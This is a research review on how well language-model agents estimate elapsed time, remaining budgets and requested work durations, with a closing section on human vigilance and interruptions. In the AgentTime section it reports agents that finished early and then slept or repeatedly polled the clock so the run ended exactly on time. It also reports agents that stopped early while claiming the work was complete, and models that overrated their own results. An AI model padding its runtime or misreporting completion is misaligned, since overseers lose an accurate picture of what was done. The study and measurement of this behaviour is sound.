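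## Experiments on whether models register passing time and shrinking budgets

An agent that accepts its deadline can still miss it if it misjudges how long its work takes or how much of its budget is left. Researchers have tested how well models judge both, mostly with tasks that last seconds or minutes. The models date from 2024 to the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Estimates of running time

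Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as fixing a bug, summarizing a text or writing a haiku, and asked them beforehand how many seconds each would take. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The table compares the estimates with the actual times. A correlation of 1 means the two rose exactly in step, and 0 means they had no such relationship.

| Model | Median estimate, relative to actual time | Correlation |
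|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 times as long | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 times as long | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 times as long | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 times as long | 0.18 |

GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024) could partly predict which tasks would take longer, but they gave times on a human scale, up to minutes for work they finished in seconds. The two small open models came closer to the right scale, but their estimates had almost no relation to the individual tasks.

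GPT-5's median overestimate was 7.8 times at its lowest reasoning effort and 3.8 times at its highest. The overestimate shrank because the work took longer, which brought it closer to a human pace, not because GPT-5 had become better at estimating. Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as much text when it reasoned before answering, but its estimates did not allow for the extra time.

When Garikaparthi chose pairs of tasks at random, models could nearly always tell which would take longer, because the durations usually differed by a factor of two or more. On 26 pairs selected to be difficult, they scored between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing. In 11 of those pairs, the task labeled harder was faster, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2. This suggests that GPT-5 used difficulty as a proxy for duration, but the evidence is weak because the other three models scored close to 50% on the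 same pairs, and in four of the pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 typically overestimated how long a task had taken when Garikaparthi asked them immediately after they finished it. GPT-4o's typical answer was 42 seconds for work that had taken 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for work that had taken 19.

In the last experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o used tools to do six larger jobs, such as building a landing page and refactoring old code. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds but had predicted 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o spent about ten minutes on each of four jobs and afterward estimated roughly 6 to 30 seconds. Those estimates were at least 20 times too low, so an overseer could not have relied on them to learn how long the agent had been stuck.

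Feedback may improve these estimates. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one estimate had been, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the tasks differed before and after the correction. Garikaparthi recommends external timers and records of how long similar tasks have taken. In the overnight migration, the harness could log the time for each finished file and show the agent the average.

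### Text length as a clock

A model without a clock might still judge elapsed time by how much text has accumulated. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat length as a sign of duration. Six open models, from 2024 and early 2025, were given 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths, told that the same system had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. They were right 67% to 92% of the time, mainly by comparing lengths. This agrees with Garikaparthi's result for random pairs, since both tests needed only a rough ordering.

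Wang and colleagues then supplied token counts and timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time, as might happen on faster hardware. The four conventional models chose correctly 13% to 49% of the time, because they often still judged by length. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, followed the timestamps and scored 94% and 99%. An agent that judged time by length would miss most of the time it spends waiting for builds.

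Most of the same models also gave shorter answers when a prompt expressed urgency, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". Answers were about 5% to 11% shorter on average, depending on the set of questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model could do this just by associating hurry with brevity, without estimating elapsed time.

### Deadlines with and without a countdown

In a negotiation, even a good offer is worthless after the deadline, so failing to notice the time has clear consequences. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate the terms of a job within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at the pace of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute. Some pairs saw only the total limit, at the start, while others also saw the seconds left at every turn.

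With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, pairs of agents closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The countdown barely changed the offers or the total length of the conversations. Its main effect was on acceptance, with the odds of accepting an equally good offer under the same deadline more than six times as high.

The model negotiated well when Sehgal and colleagues limited turns instead of minutes, closing 98% to 100% of deals with limits of five to nine turns. They caution that the two situations are not fully comparable, because a long message takes more time than a short one but still counts as one turn.

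Even with the countdown, about two thirds of the timed negotiations failed. Agents made more deals when they were repeatedly told that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency than when they were given the countdown, although the reminder didn't include the time left. Some negotiations therefore failed because the agents didn't act on the deadline, even when they could see how close it was.

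In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues tested two other prompts on three models. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The table gives the change in the share of deals closed, in percentage points, compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two figures because they ran it again alongside each new prompt.

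| Model | Limit repeated | Agent told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +12.4 | +28.0 and +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +34.0 | +20.7 and +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | −2.0 | +9.0 and +19.0 |

The countdown was the only method that clearly helped all three. GPT-5.1 did even better when it tracked the time itself, which was possible partly because the prompt gave the speaking speed. Its negotiations in the original experiment averaged 627 words, or a little over four minutes of speech, so it could estimate much of the elapsed time from the transcript. A migration agent can't estimate the length of a silent build this way.

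Telling a model to track time can also make it perform worse. Without the speech delay, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals when told only the time limit, but between 21% and 60% when it had to track the time.

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without it, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and usually had time for only two or three messages. Sehgal and colleagues had no human negotiators for comparison.

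Wang and colleagues found similar differences between models in a game where the model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid before a visible countdown ran out. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up 5 seconds. Two of the four models tested reasoned more briefly as time ran out. Another was terse throughout, and the fourth shortened its reasoning after the first step even in a version without a time limit.

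### Information that goes out of date

During a long run, an agent also has to judge whether what it learned earlier is still true. Test results from 10:30 p.m. may be outdated by 2 a.m. if sub-agents have changed the code. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgment with a dataset called TicToc. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

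The 76 scenarios range from stable facts about planets to stock prices. Each conversation has three versions, which differ in how much time passes before the last question. For fast-changing information, the gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. At least five people judged whether the agent should make a new call in each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference and dropped the other 46%, so the test leaves out the closest decisions.

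Each of 18 models from 2024 and 2025 received a score that averaged two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted a new call, and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%.

Stating the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", improved the score of only a few models, by at most four points, so the difficulty was not mainly arithmetic. Timestamps often led models to make more calls overall, including ones people considered unnecessary. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, which suggests that they treated the number of turns as a sign of age. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp.

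A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues then trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse decisions. All five improved greatly on scenarios not included in the training, but it is unclear whether larger models would improve as much.

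For the migration, a specific rule should work better than a timestamp alone. The engineer could tell the agent to rerun the tests whenever another sub-agent changes a file they cover. The harness can detect these changes exactly and mark the old results as out of date, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the time whether they are still valid.

### Training a model to finish on time

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work within time limits and called the result TimelyLM-8B. They gave the model a timer it could check while it reasoned. Their main test allowed each model three quarters of the time it normally took for a question. The table shows the share of answers that arrived on time for three sets of questions: AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (generally easier mathematics).

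| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 48% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 43% | 75% |

Models given a timer didn't always use it. GPT-5.1 called it on 40% of the AIME questions and only 8% of the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it on every question but still ran late on two thirds of the AIME questions. A harness can make up for missed timer calls by putting the time in every message, but it can't make the model shorten its work in response.

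The training began with a million worked examples of reasoning under time limits, along with data from games and data science. Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the time taken *t*, the limit *T* and the accuracy score *r*:

- 0 if the answer is late
- *f*, a fixed amount, if it is on time but wrong
- *f* + *r* + λ sin(πt / 2T) if it is on time and right

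The last term, weighted by the constant λ, rewards the model for using more of its time, but the reward levels off near the limit, so the model gains little by finishing just before it. During training, Ma and colleagues also multiplied the model's generation time by a factor to simulate faster and slower machines.

On AIME, the worked examples alone raised the on-time rate from 30% to 47%, and the time-based reward brought it to 53%. Conventional reinforcement learning without time limits, applied after the examples, lowered the rate from 47% to 33%. Training a model only for correct answers could therefore undo most of the improvement from the examples.

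Finishing on time also didn't guarantee good answers. The full training raised the on-time rate on AIME by 23 points but accuracy by less than 7. Ma and colleagues also report that time limits sometimes made GPT-5.1's reasoning extremely short and lowered its scores.

Slow tools change which model is best. In text-based games, Ma and colleagues added a delay to each action. With no delay, an 8-billion-parameter model could beat a 32-billion-parameter model in the same time because it could try more actions. With delays of about 50 seconds, the larger model was consistently the best. When tools take up most of the time, the number of attempts is roughly the time limit divided by the tool's running time. In an overnight run with 20-minute builds, careful work on each attempt therefore matters more than the model's speed.

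### Displays of the remaining budget

A limit on tool calls is easier to track than a time limit, because the harness can count the calls exactly. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing an agent the count changes its behavior. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with up to 100 calls to each tool.

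Without a display, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro used very little of this budget. It made about 14 searches and opened one or two pages on average, then stopped because it considered its answer good enough or was stuck. Raising the limit from 30 calls to 100 barely changed how many it made.

Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, it raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains were small, but the tracker improved results for all three models tested on all three question sets. With a budget of 10 calls per tool, the Gemini agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it scored with a budget of 100, and cost 31% less. The tracker also includes advice on how to use tools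 at different budget levels, so the gains may not come entirely from showing the call counts.

BATS, a larger system from the same researchers, plans the search and checks each proposed answer. It then decides whether to continue, try another approach or start again with the calls that remain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same limit of 100 calls, BATS scored 24.6%, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check. Much of the improvement thus came from making the agent use calls that it would otherwise have left over.

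Anthropic has built a budget display into some of its models, a feature its documentation calls *context awareness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, receives the size of its context window at the start of a conversation and an update on the remaining tokens after each tool call. The display does not track time or money.

An agent can also do too little work because it underestimates its remaining budget. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported this behavior in Sonnet 4.5 in the fall of 2025 and called it "context anxiety". The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was almost full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. The model behaved normally after Cognition enabled a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000. This is one company's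 account of an older model, without published measurements.

Since a run can continue in a new session, the display should show which limit ends the work. If the migration agent sees only that 20,000 tokens remain, it may rush to finish. If it also sees that a new session will follow and that the run lasts until 6 a.m., it has a reason to save its notes and carry on.

### Estimates of the work that remains

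To plan the rest of a run, an agent needs to know how much budget is left and how much the remaining work will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models estimate the second amount. They included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these studies. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering web-search questions, fixing bugs in real software, and managing a simulated warehouse. The first three had token budgets, while the warehouse had limits on money, weeks and storage space.

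Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs and then replayed each one up to a given turn. They then showed the same model its usage so far and asked it either to estimate a range for the remaining usage or to indicate that it could not finish within the limit. They used replays because estimating during the original run would itself have used tokens.

On every task, each model's estimates were too low more often than too high. On the bug fixes, Opus 4.7's range contained the true remaining cost 30% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Instant's range contained it 44% of the time. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35.

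Models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, which would be after about 4:25 a.m. in an eight-hour run starting at 10 p.m.

Late warnings could still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared success impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But in about half of the failed runs, the model never gave such a warning. Since some warnings are false, the engineer may prefer to have them trigger a check-in instead of a hard stop.

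Training improved simple warnings more than precise forecasts. After the small model Qwen2.5-7B trained on the box-pushing puzzles, its predictions of whether a run would succeed were right about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. The share of its predicted ranges that contained the true remaining cost rose from 10.5% to 47%. Results were better for web search and the warehouse but poor for bug fixes, where the trained model judged success correctly only 29% of the time. Models trained on the puzzles and tested on web search, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their score on the task they trained for. A developer therefore can't assume that training on short puzzles will produce good forecasts for a code migration.

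These low estimates seem to contradict Garikaparthi's finding that GPT-5 expected its work to take about six times as long as it did. The difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Garikaparthi asked for an estimate in seconds before the work began and gave no feedback, so the model had mainly human durations to go by, and people are much slower. Lin and colleagues asked for an estimate in tokens partway through and showed the usage so far, which gave the models a scale. The models still had to predict how many more attempts the task would need, and they usually expected too few.

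Some of Garikaparthi's results fit this explanation. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks but 0.39 times for very hard ones. However, neither study had the same model estimate both seconds and tokens on the same tasks, so differences between the models may also contribute.

A visible clock therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the migration agent has finished 100 of 400 files. The clock shows that four hours have passed and four remain, but the agent may still predict that it will finish the other 300 by morning. At its current pace, it will finish only 100 more. The harness can make this projection without the model. In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues found that a similar projection often predicted spending as accurately as the models did, though the models usually predicted storage space better. If the harness showed the agent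 its projection at 2 a.m., the agent could use the remaining four hours on the files the engineer needs most.

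## AgentTime: tests of whether agents can work for a requested time

*Duration-following* means working on a task for as long as the person requested, such as when someone leaving for a meeting tells an agent to keep improving a piece of code for the next two hours. It takes less foresight than predicting how much work remains, because an agent with a clock only has to keep going and stop at the right moment. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on this skill. The study appeared in October and used newer models and much longer tasks than most earlier work on time perception and budgets. The agents also had to forecast how long tasks would take and, after finishing some of them, estimate how long the work had taken.

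### How the test works

The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks. Almost a quarter are difficult exam questions. The others require tools for work such as repairing software, operating a desktop computer, editing slides, reproducing a paper's results or training a small language model.

Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added one instruction to each task, stating how long to work. They tried three durations for each task, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Across all tasks, the requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents had a clock tool. An external timer measured each run, and a cutoff unknown to the agents ended any run that reached twice the task's longest requested time.

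A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factors by which runs missed the requested time in either direction. For a ten-minute request, a run that ends after 5 or 20 minutes is off by a factor of 2.

| Agent | Runs on time | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times |
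| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times |

The 5% margin is strict for short requests, since a 75-second request allows an error of less than four seconds. On 34 tasks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined more closely, Astra ran late on 30 of the 32 shortest requests but on none of the 33 longest (15 to 80 minutes). Astra's overall figure of 63% therefore understates how well it keeps to longer requests. There is much less evidence about multi-day work, because only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. The study also used only one wording of the instruction, so a different one might improve Fable's results.

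### How much the request changes the running time

An agent can also be on time by accident. Asked to work on a bibliography for 2.5, 10 and 40 minutes, Fable worked for 6.7, 9.9 and 13.6 minutes. The 10-minute run counted as on time, but Fable had adjusted its working time very little to the request.

The within-task slope measures this adjustment by comparing runs of the same task. With a slope of 1, doubling the request doubles the running time. With a slope of 0, the request makes no difference, and with a slope of 0.5, doubling the request makes the run about 41% longer. (It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the running time against the logarithm of the request.)

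On 16 of the tool-using tasks, the slope was 0.13 for Fable, 0.62 for Sol and 0.87 for Astra. At those slopes, when the requested time is 16 times as long, Fable runs about 1.4 times as long, Sol 5.6 times and Astra 11 times. In the full study, Astra ran about 12 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest.

Fable did work longer when asked to on some open-ended tasks. On one problem from ALE-Bench, a set of optimization contests in which a better answer is nearly always possible, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its running time was always well short of the request but grew roughly in proportion to it. The requested time probably has more influence on optimization problems because they have no natural end, whereas Fable seems to treat finishing an exam question as a reason to stop.

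*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in later models. It gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with a time limit instead of a requested duration. Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the limit on average, whether the limit was a few minutes or many hours, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all of every limit. Stopping before a time limit doesn't break an instruction, but the consistent shares suggest that the Claude models plan around a stated time on this type of work.

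### Swapping the harnesses

Fable and Astra differed in both model and harness, so either could explain the gap between them. The researchers had concluded in an earlier forum post about older models, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, that the harness also determines how long an agent runs. GPT models, for example, took about 2.5 times as many steps in Claude Code as in Codex.

AgentTime ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on the 34 tasks. The table compares 98 runs of each model in each harness.

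| Model and harness | Runs on time | Slope, exam questions | Slope, tool-using tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 60 of 98 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Astra in Claude Code | 26 of 98 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Fable in Codex | 1 of 98 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Fable in Claude Code | 5 of 98 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The slope differed by about 0.7 between models but only about 0.15 between harnesses. Fable typically ran 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, but its run times in Codex were no closer to the requested time.

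Astra's drop from 60 on-time runs to 26 is harder to interpret, because the swapped runs also went through a different online provider. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that provider, the number on time fell from 12 to 7. Astra's steps in Claude Code also took a median of 25 seconds on the exam questions, so one extra step could make it miss a 75-second request.

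Fable was late partly because it started its count too late. On difficult questions, it did most of its thinking before it looked at the clock, then measured the requested time from that first reading. In one run with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A harness that put the start time in the first message might prevent this mistake.

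### Sleeping and re-checking

An agent can end on time without using all of that time for the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on tool-using tasks. They counted an agent as still working if the result changed in the last fifth of the run, or if a job that the task needed was still running then. Fable met this test in all 4 of its on-time runs, but Astra met it in only 11 of 49. In the other 38, Astra had apparently finished. It re-checked its earlier work in 24 and used a sleep command to wait until the time was up in 14. Sol used a sleep command in 3 of its 13 on-time runs.

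The study's headline figure for sleeping is lower, 14 of 158 Astra runs (9%), because it includes exam questions and runs that ended early or late. The figure of 14 of 49 (29%) is more relevant to an overseer who sees that a long task ended exactly on time. Both samples are small, and the on-time runs come mostly from three benchmarks.

Re-checking can be useful, for example if it finds a bug, and it isn't always clear from the transcripts whether it was worthwhile. But some activity was clearly padding. For example, when asked to work on one exam question for 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

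Sleeping can also be the right thing to do. In a post about its SentinelBench tests, Microsoft gives the example of an agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale, where reloading the page won't make the sale start sooner. The agent should watch for a change and wait until then to act, but current agents often keep acting needlessly or give up after a few attempts.

In the overnight migration, sleeping would cost almost nothing, but it would hide when the work ended. An engineer who sees that the run stopped at 6:00 a.m. may assume the migration took all night and plan the next one accordingly, even though the agent finished at 1:30. To show this, the harness can record when the code last changed and how long each sleep command ran.

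Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not treat sleeping or stopping early as a sign that an agent is evading its monitors. But they worry that agents could also use better awareness and control of time for ends their overseers do not want, and they recommend that safety evaluations keep measuring these abilities.

### Whether the extra time helps

Asking agents to work longer seldom improved their scores. Depending on the agent, scores were the same for the longest and shortest requested times on 62% to 64% of tasks, and higher for the longest on 23% to 25%. Astra's results are the best test of whether extra time helps, because Fable used so little of it. Astra's score rose on 23% of tasks but fell on about 13%. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance.

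The choice of tasks also limits how much extra time can help. About half are graded pass or fail, so an agent that passes after two minutes can't score higher by working for thirty. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents three hours for each task, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks, 34 of them within the first hour. Extra time helps when an agent would otherwise leave work undone. On one desktop task in AgentTime, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

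Cole and colleagues found a different result on engineering problems that have no pass mark and always leave room for improvement. All six models they tested at different time limits scored higher with more time. Doubling the time from half the limit to the full limit added about 11 points out of 100 for Fable 5.2 and 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

The stated time can affect the result even when an agent doesn't use it all. Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the longer limit, although 38 of its 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. The task allowed twelve test flights, and Opus stopped soon after the last one. It typically made that flight after 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with the four-hour limit, so the longer limit gave it more time to improve the design between flights.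 A sixteen-hour limit added another 10.8 points. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked for about an hour and a half and scored the same whether its limit was eight or sixteen hours.

Many agents also stop while they could still improve their work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. About two thirds ended because the agent stopped, typically after a third of the budget. In 87% of those cases the agent claimed in its last message that the work was complete, and only 3% of the last messages mentioned time. Agents checked the clock at least once in only a tenth of all the runs.

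To find out how much higher the agents might have scored if they hadn't stopped, Zheng and colleagues looked at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at the stopping point but kept working. Those runs gained an average of 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark with a 20-hour limit.

Overconfidence probably contributes to these early stops. In preliminary tests for AgentTime, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their own work about 20 percentage points too high on average, but Opus 5 usually rated itself too low. Cole and colleagues found a similar overestimate, 21 points, when they asked newer models to predict their scores on unseen test cases.

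A harness can use some of the leftover time by starting a fresh attempt whenever the agent quits and keeping the best result. Zheng and colleagues calculated from their recorded runs that this would raise scores by 4.4 points on the first benchmark and 3.5 on the second. Keeping the best result requires a reliable way to compare attempts. Without one, extra work can make the final result worse. Cole and colleagues saw some agents continue past their best aircraft design and submit an inferior one.

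Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that the right behavior depends on the task. An agent should answer an exam question as soon as it can, but on open-ended work it should use all the time the user requested. The migration is closer to the exam question because it is complete once every file runs correctly on the new framework, so "Work for eight hours" would be a poor instruction. The engineer could instead tell the agent to finish the migration, stop by 6 a.m., and record when the last file passed its tests. If the engineer wants the agent to use any spare time, the instruction should name an open-ended job, such as speeding up the slowest database queries.

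### Forecasts of running time

To test forecasting, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes it would need for each of the 222 tasks. They then compared the answers with how long the agents took in separate runs with no requested duration or time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
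| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

Astra kept to requested times within a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts were off by a typical factor of 2.9. An agent can keep to a requested time by watching a clock, but to make a forecast it has to know the task and its own speed. Fable was the best of the three at forecasting and the worst at keeping to requested times.

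A reader of the forum post objected that Garikaparthi and others had already found that models overestimate their running time. The researchers replied that many of Garikaparthi's tasks took less than a few minutes, and that they wanted to test current agents in their own harnesses on longer work. AgentTime's longer tasks did show that forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual running time, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones even though they usually overestimated both.

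The preliminary study found that older models had much less of this ability. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from ProgramBench, a benchmark that supplies a compiled program and its documentation but not its source code. Before starting, each model had to write down how many minutes the task would take.

| Model | Average forecast | Average running time | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 |
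|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% |

Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs. This made Opus 4.8 look far more accurate than GPT-5.5 because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. On programs that Opus finished in less than 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as those of GPT-5.5. In a later test with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, extra information did not reliably improve the forecasts. When Sol could read the documentation and try out the program first, it predicted longer times but was no more accurate.

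Another preliminary test examined whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimate their own time by simply reporting how long a person would take. Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. For one large program, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. The models therefore allow for their own speed, but usually not enough.

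### Estimates after the work is done

Agents were much better at estimating time after a run, if they could see evidence of how long it had taken. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long each of 23 tasks it had finished had taken, under five conditions. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. They were nearly as good when the agent had only its ordinary tools, when it had no tools, and when the researchers sent the model a rebuilt transcript outside its harness.

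The errors grew when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the transcript. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions. On the other tasks, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable. Astra often gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best guess. The researchers also removed the models' encrypted reasoning in this condition, so the missing timestamps may not explain the whole increase. The forum post reports a similar loss of accuracy for pauses in AI Village, a long-running public experiment with groups of agents.

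Every transcript the researchers examined contained some record of time, such as the duration of a test or the date on a file, and many agents searched for these records when asked how long they had worked. The length of a transcript also gives some indication of running time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less well, at 0.86 and 0.48.

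An agent that continues in a new session, with only a short summary of its earlier work, may lose most of these clues.

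## Experiments on the people who receive check-ins

A punctual, accurate report from an agent helps only if someone reads it and notices what is wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events, and they later began studying how people cope with interruptions. More recently, several groups have tested people who supervise language-model agents.

### Watching for rare faults

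During World War II, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, describes his "Clock Test", published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for up to two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

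Later experiments found a similar decline in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. People also detect fewer signals when the signals are rare or irregular, or when they appear among harmless events in quick succession. An agent's log has all of these features, with thousands of routine lines and perhaps one serious mistake in a night.

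In many experiments, the decline occurred because people became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, though they could still distinguish signals from other events. Rest alone might not fix this. An engineer who has read twenty clean reports may need stronger evidence to suspect a problem in the next one. People who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals became rare.

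Most of these tasks were much simpler than reading code, and results for complex displays conflict. In one experiment, the decline was steeper when people monitored three displays at once. In others, people monitored up to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. The half-hour figure may therefore not apply to code review, but the research gives little reason to expect that an engineer could reliably watch a scrolling log for hours.

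### The cost of an interruption

With periodic reports, an overseer doesn't have to watch an agent constantly, but each report can interrupt other work. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a task with seven steps that they had to repeat in a fixed order. About every six steps, the students had to type a short code before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students performed the wrong step next, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The interruptions did not increase mistakes within steps, and their effect on step order disappeared after the first step following an interruption.

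Even a very short interruption can therefore make people lose their place. An engineer who approves an agent's command while working through a deployment checklist might skip an item. In the interval formula, K should account for such errors as well as the time spent on each check.

Interruptions were less harmful in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008). Forty-eight people played a human resources manager and answered 12 emails under each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged with a question about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the questions, the interrupted sets took 20 to 21 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for the uninterrupted set. Whether the questions related to the emails made no significant difference to speed. When interrupted, people wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors, but their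 average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

The difference between the two experiments may come from the tasks. An inbox shows which emails remain, while Altmann and colleagues' students had to remember their place. An agent's interruptions may therefore be less disruptive to overseers who keep a written record of their own progress.

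### Holding a message for a better moment

A system can also wait for a better time to interrupt. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied *bounded deferral* in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. With this method, a system holds a message until the recipient is free or a set maximum delay has passed.

Researchers recorded 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees. Each employee had set rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, so a short delay would often be enough to avoid interrupting one. For two employees, the researchers also compared a week of incoming email with the times when each was busy. A maximum delay of four minutes would have cut alerts during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to 0 for the other. These figures are calculated from records and don't measure whether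 people worked better with the delays.

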